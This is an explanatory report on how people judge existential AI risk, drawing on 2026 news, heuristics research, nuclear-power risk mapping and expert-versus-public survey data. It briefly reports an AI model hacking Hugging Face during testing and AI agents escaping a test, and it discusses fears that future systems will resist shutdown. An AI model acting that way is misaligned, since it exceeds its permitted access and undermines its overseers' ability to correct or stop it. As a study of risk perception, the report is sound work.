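# How people judge unfamiliar, existential-scale risks from AI

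## What is being judged, and why it is hard

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or do damage from which humanity's prospects never recover. Nobody has seen such an event, so people judge how likely it is and how bad it would be from arguments, comparisons with other technologies, their feelings about AI, and the opinions of people who seem knowledgeable. Psychologists have studied judgements like these for half a century, starting with floods, power stations and causes of death, but their work on AI is much more recent.

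In September 2026 the subject reached a very large public. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", which International Business Times (2026) described as the line that spread, in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed him. He wrote of the chance that AI could kill all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

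Both men were talking about future AI. Coxon told CNN that there was no extinction risk at present. According to *Anthropic researcher believes more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (MyJoyOnline, 2026), Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how later ones might kill everyone. So people outside the field had to judge the danger of machines that nobody had built, without an account from Hubinger of how the harm might happen.

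People who can't check an argument tend to judge the speaker instead. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the warnings about AI could be "PR and marketing". But Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, according to *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* (Mint, 2026). That is decent evidence that he was sincere, but rather weak evidence that he was right. Other experts flatly disagreed with him. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, said "We are very far away" in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (Broad and Metz, 2026), and added that an escaped virus worried him far more than an escaped AI.

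Readers did not even get a stable version of the claim. Coxon's sentence has a deadline, around 2030, and no number. Hubinger's has a number and a later deadline, around 2036. The Irish Times (2026) ran the two together, credited the "whistleblower" with a forecast of more than 10% by the next World Cup, and asked why anyone would then invest in a pension. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a sceptical essay, made the same slip with the date. It matters more than it may seem to. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. (Hubinger gave no such schedule, and his 10% was a floor.)

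### Likelihood, severity and salience

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Extinction risk* refers only to the risk that every human dies. If humanity survived under a tyranny it could never remove, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction.

Journalists often blur the distinction between mass death and existential catastrophe. Broad and Metz ask how scientists assess the risk of a pandemic "that would wipe out most human life", and answer with Oxford researcher Toby Ord's estimate of one in 30 over a century. But Ord's figure is for an existential catastrophe, so it excludes a pandemic that kills most people but leaves the rest able to rebuild, which their question includes.

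*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. It is one way extinction could happen, but a person can consistently think loss of control likely and extinction unlikely. Broad and Metz note that, at present, a company can shut off a system that misbehaves. The worry is that future systems will resist being shut off.

The remaining terms concern the person judging the risk. *Judged likelihood* is how probable they say an outcome is, in numbers or words. People in the AI industry call their own probability of an AI disaster their "p(doom)". *Judged severity* is how bad they say the outcome would be. *Salience* is how readily the risk comes to mind and how high it ranks among their concerns.

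People can judge a risk to be both severe and likely, yet rarely think about it. For example, a woman who owns a house on a flood plain might say that a flood through the ground floor would ruin her, and that one will quite likely come in the next thirty years, but admit that she last thought about it when she signed the mortgage. A pollster who asked only what worries her most would not hear about floods, and might wrongly conclude that she thinks them improbable.

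Behaviour doesn't clearly show what people believe either. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) reports in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that people refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, but you can't tell from the refusal alone whether they think a flood is unlikely, think it is bearable, or don't think about it. The pension in the Irish Times example is also consistent with sincerely giving extinction a 10% chance, because that leaves a 90% chance of a future in which the money may be useful.

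### Why the usual aids fail

For most dangers, people can improve their estimates by consulting data. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people see airlines as dangerous compared with cars, "when they're really not". Crash records let him say so with confidence. (He also thinks AI alarms people because they neither understand it nor feel in control of it, qualities that risk researchers measure as unfamiliarity and dread.) Shendruk calls the 10% figure for extinction by AI "a hunch with a percent sign" because it has nothing behind it comparable to the physics and long records used to forecast rain, or the century of safety data used to calculate the odds of dying in a plane crash.

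Lack of precedent alone does not make a risk impossible to estimate. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, yet NASA puts the chance of an impact this century that would endanger human existence at essentially zero. Astronomers can track the objects and estimate how often large ones strike. That frequency is a *base rate*, meaning how often a kind of event happens among comparable cases. AI is harder because it is unclear which cases are comparable. No new technology has caused human extinction so far, but many species that met a more capable competitor have died out. The estimate depends mostly on which comparison is used, and no data determine which one is right.

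People judging existential risks from AI also lack feedback. A weather forecaster finds out every evening whether she was right, and over the years she can learn how often the events she gives a 10% chance actually happen. Even with feedback, people learn slowly. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answer to a factual question. At first, the true answer fell outside 34% of the ranges. After scoring and a long explanation of the problem, it still fell outside 19%, compared with the 2% expected from a well-calibrated group.

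Forecasters of extinction can expect little correction from events. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts, and if it survives, that may be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and a bystander trusts them equally. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99%, so after ten years of waiting the bystander should favour the second by only about 52 to 48.

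The historical record is also a poor guide to extinction risk, because nobody would be left to look back on a human extinction. People see a history without one whether the species was safe all along or merely lucky. Survival so far is therefore less reassuring than a long run of safe flights, since other passengers and regulators would have been around to observe a crash. But survival isn't evidence of danger either. Advanced AI is so new that the long past would not be informative about its risks anyway.

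Shendruk concludes that p(doom) figures are meaningless. I think the missing record supports a narrower conclusion, that both low and high estimates lack statistical support. Etzioni's "very far away," for example, isn't based on anything comparable to crash statistics.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what the forecaster wishes for. She also thinks the lower published estimates are probably closer to the truth, though this is also a guess. Without a record of past outcomes to correct their estimates, people are more easily swayed by mental shortcuts.

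### The first list of suspects

Yudkowsky's chapter was an early attempt to say which shortcuts those might be. Psychologists in the heuristics-and-biases programme study the rules of thumb (heuristics) that people use and the regular errors (biases) that result. Yudkowsky asked how these would affect people's judgements of global disasters.

The *availability heuristic* is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a week of news about a plane crash, a traveller feels safer in her car, though driving is no safer than before. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people wrongly ranked homicide above diabetes and stomach cancer as a cause of death, and a follow-up found that such errors closely matched what newspapers reported.

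Memory can push people's judgments of AI risk either way. Nobody remembers an extinction, and Yudkowsky suspects that people underestimate the risk for that reason. But many people remember *The Terminator*, and since July 2026 they can also remember an OpenAI model that hacked another company, Hugging Face, during testing. People may see that hack as a first step towards something larger, or they may treat it as the most that AI can do, just as people on flood plains tend to prepare for nothing worse than the worst recent flood.

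Someone who uses the *affect heuristic* judges both risk and benefit by a single good or bad feeling. A keen motorcyclist, for example, finds riding both wonderful and not very dangerous. Ganzach (2001) found that financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks to be either high in return and low in risk or low in return and high in risk. With familiar stocks, they expected more return from more risk, as economists would. By the same logic, fondness for a helpful chatbot should make people judge AI less risky, and dislike of AI companies should make them judge it more risky. Yudkowsky gives himself as an example. He once expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology, and felt "not the least anxiety" about it.

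*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, as when a house's asking price changes a buyer's idea of what it is worth. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at a low number and 45% when it stopped at 65. Hubinger's 10% could similarly raise the estimate of a reader who would otherwise have said 1% and lower that of a reader who would have said 50%.

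*Framing* is presenting the same issue with a different emphasis, wording or example. A patient may agree more readily to an operation if told that nine in ten patients survive it than if told that one in ten die. Yudkowsky describes a closely related effect, in which people gave an airport safety measure 10.4 points of support out of 20 when it would save 150 lives, and 13.6 when it would save 98% of 150 lives. Framing can raise or lower judged AI risk, depending on the wording. The Irish Times ended its article by putting the odds on humans still existing in 2030 at "almost 90 per cent", which is equivalent to a chance of just over 10 per cent that they won't.

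*Scope neglect* is the tendency to respond in much the same way to harms of very different sizes. Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Scope neglect bears more on how severe people think a harm would be than on how likely they think it is. People could see extinction as hardly worse than a disaster that kills a million people, or be nearly as alarmed by a vivid smaller disaster as they would be by extinction.

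Some of the other biases the chapter suspects fit September 2026 rather well. Added detail can make a story seem more probable, although each detail can only make it less so. Professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than other forecasters gave to the break alone. Hubinger, who named no route to extinction, may therefore have sounded less plausible than someone with a detailed scenario, even though his claim covers every route. The same error can make detailed reassurances seem more probable.

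Other people's calm also affects how people judge a risk. In experiments by Latané and Darley, 75% of people who were alone in a room reported smoke entering it, but only 10% did so when two actors beside them ignored it. A reader who sees everybody go to work as usual after Hubinger's post is in a similar position, and so are the people she sees, because they also see others carrying on as usual.

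None of these experiments was about AI. Yudkowsky acknowledged that "there is not yet experimental literature specific to the psychology of existential risks", so he extrapolated from experiments involving birds, stocks and smoke. He was also not neutral, at least by the time Shendruk listed his p(doom) at over 95%. In explaining why so few people act on existential risks, he gives almost only reasons people would worry too little, although several of the same biases could make them worry too much.

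He warns readers against using the list to attack ideas they dislike, since anyone who knows enough biases can attribute any such idea to one of them. Even if Hubinger's readers learned that they had anchored on his 10%, they still would not know whether 10% was too high.

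## Nuclear power: why dreaded and unfamiliar hazards seem riskier

Nuclear power is a closer precedent for AI than the examples of birds and smoke that Yudkowsky had to rely on. Like AI, it was a new technology that specialists built, outsiders could not check for themselves, and some people feared might kill enormous numbers of people. Psychologists began measuring those fears in the 1970s and published their first large study a year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

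*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) started from the policy question of how much danger a society should accept from a technology in return for its benefits. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, had proposed answering it with economic data. He reasoned that if Americans put up with the deaths that cars cause, they must think cars are worth it. In 1969 he concluded that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones that others impose on them. But this method only works if people know the risks they run and could do something about them. Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly instead.

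### Thirty hazards and nine scales

Their 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, handguns, surgery, cars and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a rerun of the study decades later with nearly the same wording, which makes the procedure easy to follow. One group judged each item's benefits to society, and another judged the risk of dying from it. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a risk score of 20 meant twice the risk of the safest item. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable as it stood and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. The instructions called the task "difficult, if not impossible", but compared it to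 voting on laws about nuclear power or handguns.

In *How safe is safe enough?* Fischhoff's group reported that people generally thought the current risks were too high. This conflicted with Starr's assumption that a society finds the risks it lives with acceptable. The group also found little systematic relationship between how risky and how beneficial people thought the 30 items were.

In the last part of the questionnaire, which turned out to matter most, participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take on the risk voluntarily; whether death is immediate or delayed; how well the people exposed know the risk; how well scientists know it; whether skill or care can protect you; whether the risk is new; whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers; whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut dread; and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.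 None of the nine is about how likely a mishap is.

### How nine scales become a map

Nobody can picture 30 hazards in nine dimensions, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding out whether many measurements mostly repeat a few. It goes roughly like this. First, average everyone's ratings, which leaves a table with 30 rows (the hazards) and nine columns (the scales). Next, take the columns two at a time, which gives 36 pairs, and calculate how closely each pair rises and falls together across the hazards. If hazards with delayed effects also tend to be ones that the people exposed know little about, those two columns carry much of the same information. Then look for a small number of underlying scores, called factors, that will approximately reproduce all nine columns. With two factors, D and U, the approximation is:

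rating of hazard *h* on scale *s* ≈ a*ₛ* × D*ₕ* + b*ₛ* × U*ₕ*

Here each rating is measured from the scale's average. The hazard's scores on the two factors are D*ₕ* and U*ₕ*, and the "loadings" a*ₛ* and b*ₛ* show how strongly the scale is related to each factor.

Researchers calculate the factors from people's ratings and then choose names for them. In the 1978 data, the ratings for mass death, certain death and gut dread went together, and the researchers called that factor dread. The other factor combined newness, involuntariness, delay, and ignorance among both scientists and the people exposed. They called it unknown risk, which this report calls unfamiliarity. They also made the two factors uncorrelated, so the independence of dread and unfamiliarity is not a discovery about the mind.

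Hazards can be plotted on a map, with dread on the horizontal axis and unfamiliarity on the vertical axis. Nuclear power was far towards the top-right corner, at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, and a long way from cars. Slovic and his colleagues later extended the work to some 90 hazards, and *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (1985) described how people saw some of them. Microwave ovens were high on unfamiliarity because their effects seemed delayed and poorly understood. They were low on dread because people chose to use them and did not expect them to cause a catastrophe. Cars raised few concerns of either sort, though they kill far more people each year than nuclear power does.

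In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reviewed this work and reported that dread mattered most. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople judged it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity was more weakly related to each of these judgments. For example, people were fairly relaxed about microwave ovens even when they were unsure how microwaves might affect them.

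### First or twentieth

Slovic also compared how four groups ranked the 30 hazards. League members and college students both put nuclear power first. Members of a business and professional club put it eighth, and professional risk assessors put it twentieth. The assessors put cars first and X-rays seventh, while League members ranked X-rays 22nd.

The X-rays show that people weren't simply afraid of radiation. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) describes the same pattern in later surveys. The public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks and medical X-rays and radon gas as much lower ones, while most radiation experts worry less than the public about the first pair and more about the second. Slovic attributes some of this to trust in whoever manages the hazard. Patients usually trust their doctors and want the treatment, and radon comes from the ground rather than from a company.

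The experts and the other three groups gave nuclear power much the same ratings on the nine scales, including those for dread and the potential for catastrophe. But the experts didn't treat these qualities as making it riskier, and their rankings followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year.

Laypeople also thought that nuclear power killed few people in a year. When Slovic's group asked for estimates, League members and students gave it the lowest annual death toll of the 30 hazards. But when asked about an exceptionally bad year, many respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths. So nuclear power's top ranking seems to come more from how severe people thought a disaster could be than from a belief that reactors were already killing people. Severity can't fully explain which hazards people call risky, because most of the 30, such as bicycles, have few or no disastrous years.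 Relative to annual deaths, dread raised the judged risk of nuclear power, and familiarity lowered that of X-rays.

In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study, first done with about 75 civic-minded Oregonians in the 1970s. They paid 83 Americans $3 each to take part online and dropped eight for not reading the instructions. The same two factors appeared, and the order of perceived risks had hardly changed. Nuclear power came second with a risk score of 64, behind handguns at 77 and ahead of motor vehicles at 50. It scored 58 for benefits, close to motor vehicles at 60, so people probably didn't rate it as risky because they thought it useless. Dread had even more influence than in 1978, and was more closely associated with involuntary and uncontrollable risks. Both samples were small, but they were 35 years apart and the researchers recruited them in completely different ways.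 The Fukushima accident of 2011 may have kept nuclear power near the top, but it already ranked there in 1978.

### Accidents as signals

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody, and Slovic thought it would cause few if any later cancer deaths. Yet he argued that no other accident in American history had cost society so much. It ruined the plant owner's finances, brought stricter and more expensive regulation, and hardened opposition to reactors in general.

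His explanation was that people treat an accident as a *signal*. They learn little from a train wreck, even one that kills many passengers, because they already know that trains sometimes crash. But a small accident in a system that people think nobody properly understands may be a warning of worse to come. On this account, how much an accident alarms people depends less on its death toll than on the hazard's position on the map.

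It can be sensible to become much more worried about nuclear power after a single accident. Suppose a woman living near a reactor has heard an engineer say that serious accidents happen once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a critic say once in 1,000. She has no idea which of them to believe. The chance of a serious accident within the first 500 years of operation (50 reactors running for ten years, say) is about 5% on the engineer's figure and 39% on the critic's. If one happens, she should now think the critic is about eight times as likely to be right as the engineer. A train wreck would barely change her view of trains, because their accident rate is already well known. Her alarm about nuclear power is excessive only if she goes much further, for instance by concluding that the next accident will kill thousands.

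In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues wanted to explain why events that experts consider minor so often cause strong public concern and large costs. They argued that a hazard's effects depend on psychological, social and cultural processes that can make it seem larger or smaller. Journalists, campaigners and regulators all pass on information about the hazard, and any of them may amplify or weaken it. Allowing for both effects makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since it can explain either an uproar or the lack of one.

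It's unclear how much of the nuclear industry's later trouble came from the accident at Three Mile Island, because American orders for new reactors had already fallen sharply before 1979, largely for economic reasons. Still, the idea of accidents as signals is an obvious way to interpret the AI incidents of 2026, such as the hack of Hugging Face, in which nobody died but the system at fault was poorly understood.

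### Does the map explain people, or only hazards?

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist who studied attitudes to nuclear waste, thought that the map explained much less than it seemed to. It accounts for most of the differences between hazards, but only after researchers average everyone's answers. He argued that people's ratings of qualities like dread and newness explain only around a fifth of the variation in how risky individuals think nuclear waste is.

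An invented example shows how the same data could support both claims. Suppose dread and unfamiliarity explain 20% of the variation among single ratings, and the other 80% is personal idiosyncrasy. Averaging over 76 people reduces the idiosyncratic part from 80 to about 1 (80/76) and leaves the other 20 unchanged. The two dimensions now explain 95% of the remaining variation (20 out of 21), although they explain no more about any single person than before.

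Sjöberg also suspected that dread is partly a *result* of thinking a hazard risky, which would make it unsurprising that one predicts the other. He put more weight on people's attitudes to the technology and on their moral values. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite him for the view that these attitudes and values shape judgements of nuclear waste more than cognitive factors do. Someone who thinks it's wrong to leave poisonous waste to future generations may rate it as very risky regardless of how likely she thinks a leak is.

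In the map's defence, Slovic's group made it to explain why societies fear and regulate some hazards more than others. Governments respond to broad public opinion, so averages seem the right thing to study for that purpose. But averages can't explain why two people disagree about the same technology. Even if the map correctly placed AI among the most dreaded hazards, it would not explain why Hubinger is so much more worried than Etzioni. The circularity is harder to answer, because neither the 1978 study nor its replication changed how much dread people felt and then measured the effect on their judgement of the risk.

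### Were the laypeople wrong?

The simplest view is that the experts were right about nuclear power and the laypeople were wrong. On this view, risk means the chance of dying, the experts know how many people die, and newspapers frighten everyone else. If a government spends its safety budget on the hazards people dread and neglects the ones that kill them, more people will die. Some risk analysts therefore object to giving up expected lives to address psychological concerns, and others point out that nobody knows how to put a dread rating of 6 out of 7 into a cost-benefit calculation.

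Slovic and his colleagues thought instead that laypeople often lacked information, but that their idea of risk was richer than the experts' and largely reasonable. People care about whether those in danger agreed to the risk, whether they can protect themselves, whether the benefits go to the same people as the harm, and whether a whole town could die at once. A guide to risk controversies from the US National Academies calls the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risk misconceived, and suggests that laypeople and experts are solving different problems. Counting deaths per year is also a choice, because counting deaths per hour of exposure or years of life lost would change the order of the hazards.

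One problem with using this to defend the League members' ranking is that the question was about the risk of dying, not consent or fairness. If they answered a broader question anyway, their scores are a poor guide to what they thought about deaths. But their answers about deaths were not unreasonable, since they expected few in an ordinary year and very many in a bad one. To call that an error, a critic has to show that they overestimated the size or the chance of the disaster. The annual death toll alone is not enough evidence, because a rare disaster does not happen in most years.

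I think it's useful to ask what people mean when they call a hazard risky. Someone who says that reactors kill more people each year than cars has made a factual mistake, but someone who says that a hundred deaths are worse when a company imposes them on a town that refused the plant is making a value judgment. A single score for "risk" does not distinguish between the two. Similarly, someone might call the risk from AI very high because she thinks extinction is likely, or because she thinks it's outrageous for a few companies to impose even a small chance of it on everyone else.

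### Where AI would go on the map

In September 2026 several people explained the fear of AI in these terms. Hammitt attributed the fear to a lack of understanding and control, and also told Broad and Metz, "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones."

The statistician David Spiegelhalter has a longer list of "fear factors", which Soumaya Keynes took up in a Financial Times column that month. People feel more threatened by something that is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or fatal, and by something that is poorly understood, new or delayed in its harm. The first three belong to dread and the others to unfamiliarity. Keynes remarked that the list sounds sensible until you notice that AI satisfies all of it. (That was her application, as she reports Spiegelhalter only on fear in general.)

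Neither Hammitt nor Keynes reported actual ratings of AI on the nine scales. For most of the scales, the lack of ratings hardly matters, at least if the hazard is extinction by a future AI system. It would be new, involuntary, poorly understood and fatal, and no personal skill or diligence would save you from it. But you would have to ask people to find out whether they feel a gut dread of it or can think about it fairly calmly. Their answer matters because dread is the dimension that goes with judged risk and the wish for regulation. AI belongs beside nuclear power if people dread it, but it may belong nearer to the microwave oven if they merely find it new and puzzling.

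People may not dread AI as they dread nuclear power. Keynes points out that you may not care about the AI agents that recently escaped from a test, because they didn't break into *your* email. Most people know AI as a chatbot that they chose to use and that helps them with their work. They may judge it as patients judge X-rays, and feel no more alarm about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) than a patient having a wrist scanned feels about nuclear reactors.

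New Humanist, a British magazine, reports that campaigners are trying to make what sound like "sci-fi risks" feel more tangible, and that there had been little public protest about superintelligence. It also cites YouGov polls in which the share of Britons who put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. These polls show how people rank the possible causes, so respondents could have chosen AI while thinking extinction very unlikely, or without feeling any dread.

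A hazard could have every quality that makes people afraid and still arouse little fear, because they can't picture it happening. Extinction by AI may be an example. Judging by its qualities, it should frighten people at least as much as nuclear power did. But people who worried about reactors in the 1970s had seen photographs of Hiroshima, which helped them imagine the worst even though a reactor can't explode like a bomb. For AI, people have *The Terminator*, which is vivid but which everyone knows is fiction.

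## How experts and the public rate the same AI scenarios

Slovic's group learned the most from giving laypeople and experts the same list of hazards. Other researchers have since given both groups lists of things AI might do, from improving people's health to ending the human race. They asked about likelihood and harm separately, whereas the 1978 study used a single score for risk.

### Eighteen ways AI could go wrong

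*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) compared survey answers from 118 AI experts and 396 registered American voters, collected in October 2023. To recruit the experts, the team emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences in the previous three years, offering $50 for a ten-minute survey. Only 1.5% took part, so researchers who were unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI may be over-represented. The voters signed up for a "Survey About Societal Issues", a title that didn't attract people already interested in AI, and the team weighted their answers to match the electorate.

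Everyone judged 18 scenarios in seven classes:

- economic: monopolies, disruption of the labour market, a global financial meltdown
- ethical: discrimination, loss of privacy, extreme inequality
- misuse: terrorists making biological or chemical weapons, terrorists using AI weapons, cyberattacks
- accident: a society that can no longer tell what is true, deadly failures of safety systems
- geopolitical: war between the United States and China, a shift of power towards authoritarian states, information warfare
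- environmental: energy use that destabilises the climate
- existential: an AI takeover of the world's governments, the collapse of civilisation, human extinction

For each scenario, people used one slider to rate how likely it was "in the next decade or two", from 0% to 100%, and another to rate its impact, from negligible to catastrophic.

Both groups thought the existential scenarios much less likely than the others but more damaging. Voters gave higher ratings than experts for both likelihood and impact, and they also thought the existential scenarios likelier than the experts did. The main coefficients were:

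| Comparison | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Existential scenarios compared with others, both groups | −1.489 | +0.958 |
| Voters compared with experts, all scenarios | +0.306 | +0.649 |
| Voters compared with experts, misuse relative to other risks | +0.319 | +0.595 |
| Voters compared with experts, existential scenarios | +0.656 | none given |

A positive number means a higher rating, and zero means no difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't state the units, but they describe using beta regression, a method for answers confined to a fixed range, which normally works in log-odds. A coefficient in log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If these coefficients are in log-odds, −1.489 would turn a 50% likelihood for an ordinary scenario into 18% for an existential one. The general difference between the groups, 0.306, would turn an expert's 50% into a voter's 58%. For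 an existential scenario, 0.656 would turn an expert's 10% into a voter's 18%. These percentages illustrate the size of the differences and aren't people's average answers.

The ratings count against a simple version of the affect heuristic, in which a single bad feeling about AI determines both answers. If that were right, laypeople should have rated the scenarios they thought worst as the most likely, but they rated the existential scenarios as the worst and the least likely. The heuristic could still help explain why voters gave higher ratings than experts on both sliders.

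Some of the wording makes the answers about existential risks hard to compare. The question about the collapse of civilisation included an example in which people lose control of an automated food supply and starve, but the question about extinction had no example. As Yudkowsky pointed out, added detail can make a story seem more probable. The impact slider also stopped at "Catastrophic", so someone who put a financial meltdown at the top could not rate extinction as worse.

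Gruetzemacher's team did not claim to know which group judged the risks more accurately. They suggested that experts might have reason to play down risks they were helping to create, and that vivid subjects such as terrorism might alarm voters too much. Voters also wanted slower AI development than experts did, which fits Slovic's finding that people want more regulation of hazards they judge riskier. But over half of each group thought that international bodies and treaties should manage the risks.

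### Which fears go together

To see which scenarios people rated alike, the team also calculated the correlation between the ratings for each pair. A correlation is close to 1 if the people who rate one scenario highly also rate the other highly, and close to 0 if the two ratings are unrelated. The team grouped scenarios with correlations above 0.5.

Some scenarios clustered in much the same way for experts and voters. People who thought a terrorist attack with biological or chemical weapons would have a large impact usually thought the same of an attack with AI weapons (the correlation was 0.66 among experts and 0.71 among voters). The existential scenarios were even more closely linked. Impact ratings for an AI takeover and for the collapse of civilisation had a correlation of 0.81 among experts and 0.74 among voters.

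Voters linked far more of the scenarios than experts did when rating likelihood. Voters who expected terrorists to misuse AI also tended to expect geopolitical trouble, and those who expected geopolitical trouble tended to expect a catastrophe. Voters who thought a financial meltdown was likely also tended to expect both misuse and catastrophe. Experts mostly rated these scenarios independently. When rating impact, experts linked political harm with catastrophe more than voters did. Voters instead linked the impact of cyberattacks and of a flood of false information with economic damage.

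Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that voters link misuse to political and economic harm, and those harms to catastrophe. They may be right, but the correlations between voters' ratings do not show that voters believe one harm leads to the next. The ratings would also be correlated if some voters were more worried about AI in general and gave higher ratings on every question.

There is good evidence that people have this sort of general worry. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes an October 2025 survey by the website Clearer Thinking, which asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 AI issues. The issues ranged from weaponised drones to low-quality articles, yet concern about any one was positively correlated with concern about every other, with an average correlation of 0.48. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. If voters' likelihood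 ratings behave similarly, many pairs would have correlations near the 0.5 threshold even if voters had no theory about how terrorism, for example, leads to the end of civilisation.

### Seventy-one futures

All 18 American scenarios were harms, so they can't show whether experts expect less of AI in general or only fewer disasters. Brauner and colleagues wrote a more varied list of 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time, including that it "carries out medical diagnoses", "destroys humanity" and "is humorous". Their participants were 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany.

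Each person saw 15 of the statements and rated them on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how good or bad it would be if the statement came true. The team converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100. A likelihood score of −76 means that most answers were near the "will not happen" end, and should not be read as a probability.

On average, the experts thought the 71 developments more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). But the public thought the disasters likelier:

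| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public | Good or bad: experts | Good or bad: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 | −51 | −46 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 | −78 | −43 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 | −92 | −66 |
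| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 | −63 | −47 |
| improves our health | 69 | 20 | −19 | 5 | 56 | 24 |

The public leaned towards expecting a loss of control within ten years but against expecting extinction, so they did not treat the two as the same thing. Among the statements that the public thought likelier than the experts did, the destruction of humanity had the widest gap, at 56 points. The widest gap overall was over whether AI will be humorous, which the experts scored at 44 and the public at −18. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so an expert average could easily be off by a dozen points, but that is too little to explain a 56-point gap.

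The experts were more confident than the public that criminals would misuse AI, and much more confident that it would favour certain groups of people (67 against 13). Their average scores also varied more between statements. They seem to have expected ordinary abuses and doubted that AI would end the world, while the public rated both closer to the middle of the scale.

Members of the public thought that AI destroying humanity posed less risk to them personally than AI knowing everything about them, though only the first would kill them. They were probably taking likelihood into account, since that is part of what "risk" usually means. But for the last question they had to assume that the development had come true, and they still rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less bad than losing control of AI and clearly less bad than criminals misusing it. A score of −43 lies between the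 second and third most negative of the six options.

Scope neglect or haste could explain this. The median member of the public finished in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings. Brauner's team cautions that such quick answers reflect feelings more than careful thought.

The team write that the public felt more negatively than experts about AI destroying humanity, but their table shows that experts felt more negatively, at −81. In the American study, by contrast, voters rated the impact of the harms higher than experts did. So these surveys don't establish which group thinks an AI catastrophe would be worse. In both countries, though, laypeople thought AI was more likely to end humanity than experts did.

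### How much risk counts against benefit

Brauner's team then examined how people combine risk and benefit into an overall opinion of AI. They averaged each person's ratings and fitted an equation of this form to each group:

overall value ≈ constant − *r* × risk + *b* × benefit

Benefit counted for about three times as much as risk in the experts' overall ratings (*b* = 0.623, *r* = 0.195), and about twice as much in the public's (*b* = 0.703, *r* = 0.361). If two experts think AI equally useful but one thinks it 10 points riskier, the equation predicts that her overall rating will be about 2 points lower. Between two members of the public, the predicted difference is 3.6 points.

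The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026. Petrova (2026) writes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the study found risk "barely moved the needle" on an expert's enthusiasm for a tool, provided the benefits were high. That claim goes further than the study's equation supports, because the equation compares people with one another and provides little evidence about how one person compares tools.

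In an appendix to the earlier version, the team repeated the analysis across scenarios instead of people, using each group's average ratings for all 71. The weight on risk was then almost the same for experts (0.483) as for the public (0.504), so experts as a group rate dangerous uses of AI lower than safe ones by about as much as laypeople do. But an expert who sees more risk than her colleagues isn't much more negative about AI than they are. Differences between hazards and differences between people need separate explanations, as in Sjöberg's dispute with Slovic over nuclear waste.

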